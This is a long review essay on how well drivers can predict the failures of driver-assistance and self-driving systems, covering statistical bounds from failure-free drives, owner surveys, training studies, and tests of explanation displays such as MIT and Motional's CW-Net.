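The classifier experiments would apply to driving only if a car's failures depended mainly on what is visible in the scene, and many do not. A small error in the car's position or speed can cause a failure, and an observer who is good at spotting confusing objects will miss it. A wrong label, meanwhile, may do no harm. Mistaking animals for pedestrians seemed to help HiP-AD respond to them.

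The driver would also need roughly the same information as the machine. The experiments gave the person and the classifier the same photograph. A car may combine several cameras with lidar and a stored map, so its data may include a sign that a lorry hides from the driver. The planner's input may also lack an object that the driver can plainly see.

The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the pictures that Folke and colleagues used. If people rarely suspected an error even there, they are unlikely to suspect one more often in a car that has driven for months without a mistake, unless they know of a specific weakness. Their sensitivity might carry over better than their hit rate, but only if the car tends to fail in the situations that people find difficult.

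The language-model results depend on people being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and drivers often can't. A car that passes a parked lorry safely may have detected it, or may have been following a path that happened to miss it, and the driver will count either as a success. Drivers also see a long series of outcomes on similar roads, whereas Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer. We can't tell from their data whether seeing a series makes people's inferences better or only more confident.

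Projection is the finding most likely to carry over to driving, because it needs only a person who knows little about the machine and has to predict its behavior anyway. A fairly simple study could test this by having drivers watch clips of road scenes, rate how hard each would be for them, and predict whether a particular system will fail. Researchers could then compare those predictions with the system's actual record in the same scenes. If drivers project, their predictions should follow their own difficulty ratings even in scenes where those ratings don't predict the system's failures.

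## What drivers learn from experience and instruction

Drivers who use the car every day and can read its manual may still judge it by what they find hard themselves. Most of their experience consists of drives on which nothing goes wrong, and these teach them little about the rare situations in which the car fails.

### What 500 clean drives can show

Suppose that a car fails on a share p of its drives, independently from one drive to the next. The chance of n drives in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A common way to find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is to look for the p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

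(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 500 drives without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/500, or 0.6% per drive. At two drives a day, a rate just below this bound would mean a failure about every twelve weeks. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 drives would take 30,000 drives without a failure, or about 41 years at the same pace.

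The bound also applies only to the mix of drives that she has made. Here is an invented breakdown of her 500 drives, with the bound for each kind calculated from the exact formula:

| Kind of drive | Drives, all without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry commute | 470 | 0.6% |
| Heavy rain | 25 | 11% |
| Roadworks with shifted lanes | 5 | 45% |
| Flooded road | 0 | 100% |

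The car has never driven on a flooded road, so the driver's experience with it is compatible with any failure rate there, including certain failure. Another thousand dry commutes would not change this. She could reason that a flooded road resembles a wet one, which the car handles well, but the two would have to be similar in the features the software responds to, and she can't see what those are.

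Even the 0.6% for dry commutes is too low if she always takes the same route. Passing one junction 470 times is good evidence about that junction but weak evidence about others, especially if the planner has memorised places from its training.

### A week on the motorway

Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla’s Autopilot?*, asked drivers about situations that most of them had never encountered with the system on. Ten Iowa commuters borrowed a Tesla Model S from Monday to Friday and used its Enhanced Autopilot 2, a Level 2 system from the late 2010s, only on the divided highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City. Two training sessions had taught them how to operate it. After the week of driving, nine of them answered questions that began "What does the car do if".

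Eight of the nine said that nobody should use the system on an icy road, mainly because the ice would hide the lane markings. They did much worse on roundabouts, intersections and red lights. Only two knew that the car would respond to none of these. Four thought it would handle all three, two didn't know, and one expected it to handle roundabouts and red lights but not intersections, which have no markings to follow.

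The drivers had probably learned how much the car depended on lane markings, and could apply this to ice. Driving on the highway gave them no evidence against the guess that a car able to steer itself would also stop at a red light. But the researchers did not interview anyone before the week began, so the drivers may have held both beliefs already. Nine people are also too few for meaningful percentages, and all of them owned cars with adaptive cruise control, so they probably started with more relevant knowledge than other drivers.

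### Reliable systems and inattentive drivers

As systems improve, drivers get less practice at recognising failures and have less reason to keep watching. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year sees a dozen errors if the system makes one every 1,000 miles, but only about one if it makes one every 10,000.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot, also a Level 2 system, checked for hands on the wheel by sensing turning force. If it sensed none, a blue light flashed on the display. If the driver still did nothing, tones followed, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

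The researchers recorded 3,858 of these reminders, or about 275 per driver. As the month went on, drivers responded to them faster, so fewer reminders escalated. But drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they set off more first-stage reminders. They had learned how long they could look away before the reminders escalated. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, said in Fleet Management Weekly's *Drivers Quickly Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that.

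The drivers could learn when to expect the reminders because they got about three per trip, each with an immediate result. The system fails at the driving itself much less often. The study does not show that reliability caused the inattention, because the drivers all had the same system and were also still getting used to the car and its alerts.

Habits can also form quickly. A 2020 review by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describes a simulator study of Level 3 automation in which 30 people became more comfortable looking away and spent longer on other tasks as they used the system more. Their use stabilised after four drives, or four and a half hours. Level 3 allows drivers to look away, so this was not misuse. But four drives are very little evidence to base a habit on. Even if all four are faultless, the failure rate could still be as high as 53% by the formula above.

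### When the software changes

Software updates may also make what owners learned last month out of date. The cars in Mueller and colleagues' study ran twelve successive versions of Tesla's software, from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3, and the researchers did not examine how the changes affected drivers. If an owner's 500 clean drives were spread evenly over twelve versions, only about 42 would have been on the current one, and the upper bound for that version alone would be about 7%. This count is pessimistic because most updates probably leave most of the car's driving unchanged, but the owner can't tell which parts have changed.

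Some owners test new releases themselves. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving. One driver described trying each new release on the same stretches of road. If it did something really bad a few times, the driver stopped using the system until the next release. This is a sensible way to check whether an old problem has gone away or a new one has appeared on those roads, but it can't show how the release behaves elsewhere. Even after ten test drives without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 26% per drive.

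Changing the hardware or switching cars has similar effects. Some interviewed drivers linked sudden, needless braking to Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone. TNO gives the example of adaptive cruise control. Early versions worked only within a certain speed range and left the driver to stop the car, while later versions brake to a standstill by themselves. A driver who gets used to a later version and then borrows an older car has learned to expect automatic stopping that the older car doesn't provide.

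### What owners know

Many owners do not know which features their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans in the summer of 2025 who owned or leased cars from model year 2021 or later. According to a *Consumer Reports* catalogue, all these cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Yet 17.1% of respondents said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance.

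Drivers who were wrong or unsure about whether their car had a feature often said they lacked information and had never tried it. Those who were right and confident tended to say that they had used it, that the car gave clear feedback or that the dealer had explained it. Every car in the survey had both features, so the only possible mistake was to deny having one. The survey could not detect people who believe they have a feature that their car lacks. That mistake is more dangerous because they may wait for the feature to act.

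Owners who use their systems have less basic gaps. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, questioned 287 Chinese owners of advanced Level 2 systems, about half of them Tesla drivers. These systems can also do things such as change lanes by themselves. The owners rated 49 statements about what their system could and couldn't do, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). If R is an owner's rating and P is the perfect answer, which is always 1 or 6, the score for one statement is

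100 × (5 − |R − P|) / 5.

Someone who answers at random averages 50, and someone who leans only slightly the right way on every statement, for example by giving a true one a 4, gets 60. The owners averaged 60.4 overall:

| Subject of the statements | Average score |
|---|---|
| Functions of adaptive cruise control | 68.4 |
| Limitations of the system | 62.2 |
| Functions of lane centring | 56.2 |
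| Newer functions, such as automatic lane changes | 56.0 |

Huang and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort the owners into four groups with similar patterns of scores. Only 27 people (9%) were in the group with a strong mental model of both adaptive cruise control and lane centring. For failure prediction, that figure is a little low, because another 56 people knew less about lane centring but did about as well overall and on the system's limitations. Together, the two groups made up 29% of the owners. They were relatively well informed about limitations, but the method only compares owners with each other and doesn't show whether any of them knew enough to drive safely.

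Trust seemed to grow with experience even among owners who understood the system poorly. In the group with the weakest mental models, owners with more than a year's experience rated their trust 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than those with less than a month's. Among owners with over a year's experience, the four groups no longer differed significantly in trust. But Huang and colleagues questioned each person only once, so part of the pattern may be due to people who lost trust having stopped using the system. The comparison with beginners is also shaky, because only 23 people in the whole sample had less than a month's experience.

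Regular users of partial automation can still misunderstand the driver's role. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports on about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, around 200 for each. Among them, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Many of the users had already had to take over suddenly because the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they weren't supposed to.

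The differences between brands suggest that owners learn from more than the car's failures. IIHS points to design and marketing. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. But the three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so the system may not explain the whole gap. Feeling comfortable also doesn't mean that a driver predicts failures wrongly, since a driver may know that the car fails at roadworks and still feel relaxed on an open motorway.

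Drivers have become more confident in Level 2 technology, according to national surveys of about 2,000 drivers a year reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Trust that the technology would make a crash less likely rose, and every concern about it covered by the surveys declined. In 2025, 47% of drivers were still very or extremely concerned about malfunctions, but only 25% were that concerned about being confused over how to use it. Some of the added trust may be justified, since the technology improved in those years. The surveys did not test what drivers knew, so it is unclear whether their understanding also improved.

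### What instruction achieves

Teaching drivers about a system's limits can make them respond faster. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020) tested 78 people in a simulator at the University of Iowa. They used adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that controls only speed. All of them learned how to operate it, but only half received detailed information about its functions and limitations. The group that received this information got 93% right on a knowledge test before the drive, and the other group got 66%.

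The drivers then met several difficult situations, often with traffic in the next lane that made it hard to swerve. These are the results for four of them:

| Situation | Did the cruise control respond? | More likely to switch it off | Faster to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work zone | No | No difference | Strong-knowledge group |
| Vehicle ahead, off to one side | No | No difference | Strong-knowledge group |
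| Slow motorcycle | No | Strong-knowledge group | Strong-knowledge group |
| Slow vehicle ahead | Yes | Strong-knowledge group | No difference |

In the three situations where the cruise control did not respond, drivers with weak knowledge also came much closer to the obstacle. They had more collisions too, though there were few overall.

The slow vehicle makes these results harder to interpret. The cruise control had already begun to slow the car, but the strong-knowledge group was still more likely to switch it off. These drivers may have learned, in part, to suspect a failure more readily. But if that were all they had learned, they should also have responded faster to the slow vehicle, and they didn't. They had probably learned both some general caution and something about where the system fails.

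The effect may not be due to the instruction alone. The researchers assigned people to the two groups by their answers to a screening questionnaire, not at random, so the strong-knowledge group may have been ahead from the start. The drivers could also see and feel that the car wasn't slowing down, and their knowledge may have helped them understand this sooner without helping them predict it.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing judgement alone. In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues had 28 people sit in a driving simulator and watch videos of a partly automated car in a city. Participants were asked to press a button whenever they felt that the car could no longer cope and they would take over. One group had received specific information about the system's functions and limitations, similar to an owner's manual, and the other had received none.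 The researchers had decided beforehand which videos required a takeover. Some did not, so pressing the button every time would not have earned a good score.

The information did not appear to help. This is discouraging because the researchers had used the same description of the system to decide which answers were correct, so the informed group had read the rules that the other group had to guess. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

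The two experiments are compatible. Adaptive cruise control does one thing, and a driver who has learned that it may ignore a slow motorcycle needs only to recognise a motorcycle. On a city street, a driver has to apply a whole list of limits to a busy scene. Knowing the limits is a different skill from applying them in time, which also fits the earlier finding that fully instructed drivers near Gothenburg still hit a garbage bag or a dummy car.

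Drivers' prior beliefs may also interfere with what they learn. In *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), 16 people drove a Volvo on a public highway near Gothenburg in September 2022. The car had a real Level 2 system and what they believed was a Level 3 system, which was actually a person driving while hidden in the back. The participants received written information beforehand and detailed instructions in the car, including the conditions in which each system would work. They still made mistakes such as confusing the two modes, both with an ordinary display and with one the researchers had redesigned to prevent such errors.

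Novakazi and colleagues trace many of the mistakes to preconceptions about what an automated car can do. All 16 drivers already owned cars with adaptive cruise control, so some of their preconceptions may have come from using it. The study had no group without instructions, so it can't show how many more mistakes people would have made without them. Each driver also had only about 45 minutes on the road, and longer practice might have helped.

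Formal instruction still seems to give drivers a better understanding of Level 2 systems than trial and error, as *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) concludes from earlier research. The paper suggests offering training inside the car, where drivers want to use the system, but adds that nobody knows whether they would take it. An American survey of 1,380 people, described by TNO, gives some reason for optimism. Depending on the feature, 42% to 56% of new-car buyers remembered a dealer offering them training, and more than 80% of those said they had accepted and completed it.

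Licensing bodies could also require drivers to show that they can use such systems. To help work out what such a test should look for, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a car with simulated Level 3 automation (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). An examiner can check whether a driver responds properly to a takeover request, because the car can produce one on demand. It would be much harder to test how the driver handles a silent failure on a kind of road that neither of them expected.

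### Taking over before anything goes wrong

Some experienced drivers take over before the car fails. In the interviews with Tesla users, expecting a failure was among the most frequent reasons for switching the system off. One driver usually took over in sharp turns, having found that Autopilot did not steer enough. Others switched the system off in heavy traffic, or where the lane markings disappeared and the car tried to centre itself across two lanes.

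A few drivers applied the same caution to roads where they had not used the system. One kept the beta version of Full Self-Driving "on a very short leash" in places where they seldom drove. This caution is right, because a clean record on other roads does not show how the system will perform in those places. It may also be unusual, since the study counted 138 mentions of anticipated failure and only two of unfamiliar roads. However, the software counted only certain pairs of words that appeared close together, so it may have missed many mentions.

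Not everyone becomes more careful with practice. According to TNO, people who use driver assistance very often are more confident in it and try it in less suitable conditions, such as congested traffic, while occasional users mostly keep to safe ones. Frequent users therefore see more of what the system can do, but take more risks in the process. The Tesla users came from online enthusiast forums, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers, so they may have thought more about their cars' weaknesses than most owners do.

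It is hard to tell whether taking over early shows skill or only caution, because nobody knows what the car would have done otherwise. The drivers who named sharp turns or missing lane markings were describing real weaknesses of the systems of that time, which suggests they had learned something specific. But one driver who took over in a turn heard from a passenger that the car would have made it, "but it looked scary".

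Caution can be reasonable without any skill at all. Let c be the cost of a needless takeover, L the cost of a crash that a takeover would have prevented, and p the chance that the car is about to have such a crash. Taking over is worthwhile if

p × L > c, or p > c/L.

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, a driver should take over whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 0.01%. At that threshold, she loses nothing overall even if 9,999 of every 10,000 takeovers are needless. Even 500 drives without a failure can't show her that the risk is that low, because they rule out only failure rates above 0.6%. We should therefore expect a sensible driver who can't tell a dangerous junction from a safe one to take over early and frequently.

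The effort of taking over also depends on the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of Level 2 systems. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off. When asked about worrying situations, drivers whose systems stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would remain hands-free. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people may be reluctant to intervene if they have to switch the system back on each time. Two drivers with the same expectations might then behave differently because only one has a system that stays on, so a count of early takeovers is a poor measure of how well people predict failures.

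Even cautious drivers may not act in time if there is no obvious sign that the system is about to fail. TNO describes a simulator study in which drivers usually took over early if they expected the system to reach its limit, such as when their car followed the vehicle ahead onto a motorway exit. In a sharp curve, most waited until the car could no longer stay in its lane and gave a warning. The 31 drivers who ended up in the oncoming lane on the simulated German road also waited, and their warning came too late.

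Taking over early also keeps the driver from learning what the car would have done. Someone who takes over before every sharp turn never sees the system fail or succeed there, and won't notice if an update fixes the problem. Another of the interviewed drivers left the system on for left turns across oncoming traffic, but kept a foot right over the brake pedal. This is riskier than switching the system off, because the driver still has to react in time, but it lets the driver see what the car tries to do.

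## Explanations and warnings meant to improve prediction

Trouble-free drives and owner's manuals both leave drivers poorly prepared for rare failures, so researchers have looked for ways to help during the drive. A display can show what the software has detected, which path the car is about to take, or why it is braking. Such a display helps with failure prediction only if it makes drivers better at judging what the car will do next. Drivers may like an explanation, or feel safer with it, without getting any better at this.

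### A planner that decides through named concepts

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of explanations so far. Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds explanations to an existing planner, and tried it in a real car.

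The original planner chooses a path in four steps:

1. It takes the perception software's description of the scene and generates 146 candidate paths.
2. A neural network combines the scene with each candidate path i and produces a list of numbers, z_i, that means nothing to a person.
3. A final "reward layer", R, turns z_i into a score for how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do.
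4. The planner picks the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces the third step with two new ones. A concept classifier, C, turns z_i into one value for each of eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R′, receives only these values and scores the path. The planner then chooses

arg max_i R′(C(z_i)) instead of arg max_i R(z_i).

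A dashboard screen shows the concept values for the chosen path as percentages.

The researchers left the rest of the planner unchanged and trained the two new parts together. The classifier learned to reproduce labels attached to recorded scenes, and the reward layer learned to pick the path that the original planner would have picked. In simulation, CW-Net's driving differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure. It therefore also copied the original's faults, which it is meant to make visible rather than remove. For example, the original planner avoided a collision in only 81% of simulated runs that began from a standstill.

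Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner's choice depends only on the concept values. This does not guarantee that the labels fully describe the values. Most of the labels describe the scene, which is the same for all 146 paths, so the reward layer must rank the paths using differences that the labels do not name. The value called "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore carry other information too. The reward layer also combines all the values, so a high reading just before the car brakes is good evidence that this concept mattered, but not proof. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, goes further in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article on Motional's website, and states that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it. That was not true of two of the three events the team reports from its test track.

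### Three surprises on a test track

The researchers put CW-Net in a car with a safety driver on a private track. They made only general plans for each day and did not stage the surprises.

In the first event, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display gave a high value for "close to another vehicle", a label for scenes with a vehicle within three metres. The driver then manually drove the car further from some parked cars and switched the system back on. The value fell and the car drove off.

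This event is weaker evidence for CW-Net than the other two. The team used a simpler version in which the classifier runs alongside the original reward layer without influencing the decision, so the causal guarantee did not apply. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the pickup zone. Still, the reading led the driver to an explanation they had not considered and could test on the spot.

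In the second event, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. Just before each stop, the display showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with almost the same readings and the same pattern of speed, so the cone was not the cause. But the display did not show what the planner had mistaken for a stopped vehicle, so the driver could now predict stops at that place but not at others.

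The third event involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch the system on at lower speeds. The team later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system, which was not triggered by any concept, had stopped the car each time.

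The driver's caution was sensible, since the car's only protection was a backup meant for emergencies. But the original belief that the car would stop was correct. Someone who relied on the reading alone would have expected a collision that didn't happen. If other software can overrule the planner, a display of what the planner is using can improve a driver's understanding of the planner and still mislead her about what the car will do.

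The 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues mentions a fourth event, which the team left out because the displayed concept was not the real cause of the car's behaviour. The three published cases show that the display can correct a driver, but they can't show how often it would.

### Testing the explanations on other people

Kenny and colleagues tested whether others would learn the same lessons by showing recordings of the three events to nine Motional drivers and test staff and to 30 members of the public. Participants first watched each event without the concept display. They chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what the car would do if the scene were different, such as if the cone were absent, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then watched the same video with the display and answered again.

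Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts improved in their choice of reason, and those who did also tended to improve their predictions. Improvement included becoming more confident in the right reason or less confident in the wrong one, so some of these 35 people may have been right from the start or still wrong at the end. Nobody watched a video twice without the display, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the video again or from taking the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was wrong. With only two reasons to choose from, a display that reads "approaching stopped vehicle" also nearly gives away the answer.

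The second study had a proper comparison group. The team collected several hours of recordings on public roads in Las Vegas and chose six surprising events, such as a needless stop, and six ordinary ones. No cyclist appeared in more than three hours, so the team used pedestrians instead. The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept the answers of 99, of whom 51 saw the concept display and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. The test was a version of SAGAT, the method of freezing a scene and asking people about it. After each video, participants answered four questions about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection, meaning what the car would do if something in the scene were different.

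The table shows how much better the group with the concept display did, in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

| Questions about | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three gains during surprising events were statistically significant. The gain in projection matters most for predicting failures. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.61 means that the average person with the display did better than about 73% of the people without it. The larger gain in perception is less impressive, because those questions were about the system's inputs, which the display partly showed.

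For ordinary events, Kenny and colleagues report no significant effects and conclude that the display did no harm, but the difference of −0.51 in comprehension makes this doubtful. Between groups of 51 and 48, a difference of that size would be significant on its own (p ≈ 0.01), and it loses significance only after a correction for testing several outcomes. It is also nearly as large as the gain in projection. A display that made ordinary events slightly harder to understand could do more harm than good over a month of driving, because ordinary events are far more common than surprising ones. A larger study would be needed to settle this.

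The other main weakness is that a person was driving in all the Las Vegas recordings. For safety reasons, CW-Net only ran in the background, and the researchers picked moments when the human drove as the planner had in the earlier surprises. The correct answers to "What would the car do if ...?" therefore came from the researchers' understanding of the planner, and people with the display agreed with those answers more often. That understanding is probably good, but a test against the car's actual behaviour would be more convincing.

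### Would the benefit extend to something new?

Participants in both studies made predictions about variants of scenes they had just watched, with the explanation on screen. They did not have to predict a failure at an obstacle or layout the display had never explained. The track events give some idea of what might happen if they had to.

The driver's lesson about the cyclist should apply widely, because a planner that receives no information about cyclists will ignore them on every road. Learning that the car gets stuck near parked vehicles might help on other narrow streets. Learning that the car once reacted to a vehicle that wasn't there helps little elsewhere, because nobody knows what caused the error.

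The display could also help in a new scene without the driver having learned anything beforehand, but only if one of its concepts fits. The team's two sets of concepts include the car's speed and direction, intersections, traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians and other vehicles. Neither set has a concept for debris, animals, floodwater or the sharpness of a bend. If a hay bale were in the lane, every reading about obstacles might stay low, just as on an empty road, so the driver would have no reason to be suspicious. Kenny and colleagues suggest extending the list, perhaps with software that finds concepts without human labels.

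The concepts on the list were often wrong too. On scenes held back from training, the classifier had an average recall of 77%, meaning that it recognised a concept in 77% of the scenes where it applied. Its average precision was only 23%, so more than three-quarters of its positive readings were wrong. The usual combined measure is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

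which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average over all concepts was 0.31. The 2024 preprint gives scores of 0.33 for "approaching stopped vehicle", 0.17 for "close to another vehicle" and zero for "close to cyclist", the three concepts behind the track events.

Kenny and colleagues reply that a poorly learned concept can reveal a weakness in the planner. If the classifier can't tell a red light from a green one, the planner's internal numbers may not differ clearly between the two, perhaps because the training data included too few traffic lights. The classifier failed on the cyclist, for example, because the planner had no information about cyclists. Kenny and colleagues also expect better planners to separate concepts more clearly.

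The argument is sound but incomplete, because a low score can have another cause. The planner may respond correctly to cyclists through some combination of numbers that the classifier hasn't learned to label. An engineer can investigate which cause applies, as the team did, but a driver sees only a low percentage. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* quotes two of the researchers on the value of such data to engineers improving a system, and for now this use seems more promising than informing drivers.

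*D'BEAST* (2026) explains the choices of a simple simulated driving agent by pointing to bad experiences in its log, such as leaving the road. The method looks for past experiences whose removal would make the agent choose the action that led another version of it to fail. Requiring the choice to change in this way is a strict test of an explanation. The method found a suitable set of experiences for 46 of 47 decisions, and in 29 of these sets the experiences were earlier attempts at the same action in the same situation. But it can explain why the agent avoids a mistake only if the agent has already made a related one, so this approach too has difficulty with new situations.

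### Displays that leave the comparison to the driver

A silent failure gives the car nothing to explain, because the software has not registered that anything is wrong. A display can still help if it shows what the software has registered and the driver compares this with the road. Wang and colleagues tested the idea in their simulator study of 48 drivers, using graphics that appeared to lie on the road ahead. They divided the drivers into four groups of 12:

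- One group saw coloured boxes around the objects that the system had detected.
- One saw a green line for the path that the system was planning over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance.
- One saw both.
- One saw neither.

Each driver faced six failures that set off no alarm. In each one, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. Three of the hazards, such as roadworks, were visible from the start, and the other three were hidden at first.

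The displays had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time. Drivers took over about 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible, and in the researchers' model, their odds of taking over in time were about nine times as high. At night, they took over 0.59 seconds later than by day, and their odds of doing so in time were about one-fifteenth as high.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising drivers' awareness of the situation, which in turn went with more successful takeovers. Their analysis splits each display's effect into a part that runs through awareness and a remainder. The last column adds the two:

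| Display | Effect through awareness | Remaining effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The effects are in the statistical model's units, and only those through awareness were statistically significant. For the planned-path display, the apparent benefit of greater awareness disappears once the rest of the display's effect is added. That remaining effect is very uncertain with groups this small, so the display may have helped or harmed. The effect through awareness is also open to doubt because drivers rated their awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will naturally report having been more aware than someone who has just hit one.

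The displays' effect on trust is more worrying, because the system was failing every few minutes. The average trust score across all drivers was about 46. Drivers who saw the planned path scored 15.5 points higher than those with no display, and those who saw both graphics scored 20.8 points higher. Showing the boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, and drivers in this group rated their awareness higher than drivers with no display or with both graphics did. If a car has only one of these displays, the boxes look like the better choice.

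Boxes may still help little with hidden hazards. A system that works perfectly shows no box around a pedestrian behind an advertising board, because it can't detect the pedestrian yet. The missing box becomes a clue only when the pedestrian steps out, and by then the driver can see the danger. The planned path could give an earlier clue if it shows that the car will not slow down for the board. Wang and colleagues had too few drivers to test whether any display worked better for one kind of hazard than the other.

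The drivers had also practised with a silent failure before meeting six more in a single session. On an ordinary trip, a driver would have to notice a missing box after months with none missing. The online viewers in the study by Xiang and colleagues made little use of misidentified objects on a car's display, even in short clips.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can also be wrong while the car drives perfectly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied how such errors affect people's opinion of the car. They made short driving-simulator videos of a car dealing with situations such as a flat tyre or a vehicle cutting in, with a voice and dashboard text explaining each action. The 232 participants, mostly young adults, each watched nine situations in three versions that differed only in the explanation. For example, when the car braked for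 a pedestrian, the accurate version gave that action and that reason. The second version gave a cyclist as the reason. The third gave a cyclist as the reason and also said that the car was merging right.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort in relying on it (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
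| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, because participants could see that the driving had not changed. Confidence and satisfaction fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash if carried out. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before, but they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

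Whether it is a mistake to lose confidence in this way depends on where the explanation comes from. If separate software writes it after the decision, a wrong explanation may reveal little about the driving. If the explanation reflects what the planner is using, a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists may soon drive badly, even if it has just braked correctly. In the case of the phantom vehicle on Motional's track, a driver who saw "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road could reasonably call the explanation wrong, yet it was the best clue to what the planner was doing. Drivers can't use such clues unless they know which kind of explanation they are getting.

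The study does not show whether wrong explanations make people better or worse at predicting failures, because the car never failed and nobody had to make a prediction. Participants could also compare the three versions of each situation, which probably made the errors more obvious than they would be in a car. But the results suggest that if most positive readings on a display like CW-Net do not match the road, many drivers will probably take over needlessly or stop looking at the display.

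### Answering passengers' questions

A system can let people ask questions instead of choosing the explanation in advance. In Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 17 people watched videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes. They believed the car was driving itself, although the recordings came from cars with human drivers. They typed more than 300 questions to the car, and a researcher posing as the car answered. They asked what had happened, why the car had behaved as it did and what such cars can do in general.

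In a second experiment, 83 other people watched six such videos and took a quiz after each. One group received no explanation, one read a prepared text, one could question a language model, and one had both the text and the model. The median scores were 56.7 with no explanation, 58.3 with the model alone, and 65.1 in both groups that read the text. Being able to question the model therefore added almost nothing to people's understanding of the scenes. On a separate test of general knowledge about AI in cars, the group with both the text and the model did slightly better than the group with no explanation (68 against 64), but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

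Questions alone helped so little because people often did not ask about the scene. Only 42% of that group's questions were about what was happening in the video. The same problem would arise with silent failures, because a passenger who suspects nothing has no reason to ask whether the car has detected the van ahead.

The model, a version of GPT-3, was 95% accurate on questions about the scene. On other questions, it was 61% accurate in one group and 48% in the other. These included questions about what such cars can and can't do, which matter more for predicting failures. Current models would do much better on general questions, but a driver can't learn about gaps in her car's training from even a very good language model unless the maker supplies that information.

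The 95% is also higher than could be expected in a real car, because the model worked from correct descriptions of the scene, which experts had written after watching the videos. If a car missed an obstacle, its explanation would be based on a description that left the obstacle out. The descriptions were also about human drivers, which made some answers odd. One, written as if by the car, said that it had got too close to another vehicle because its attention was on communication. A passenger who believes this will predict the car's failures as if a distracted person were driving.

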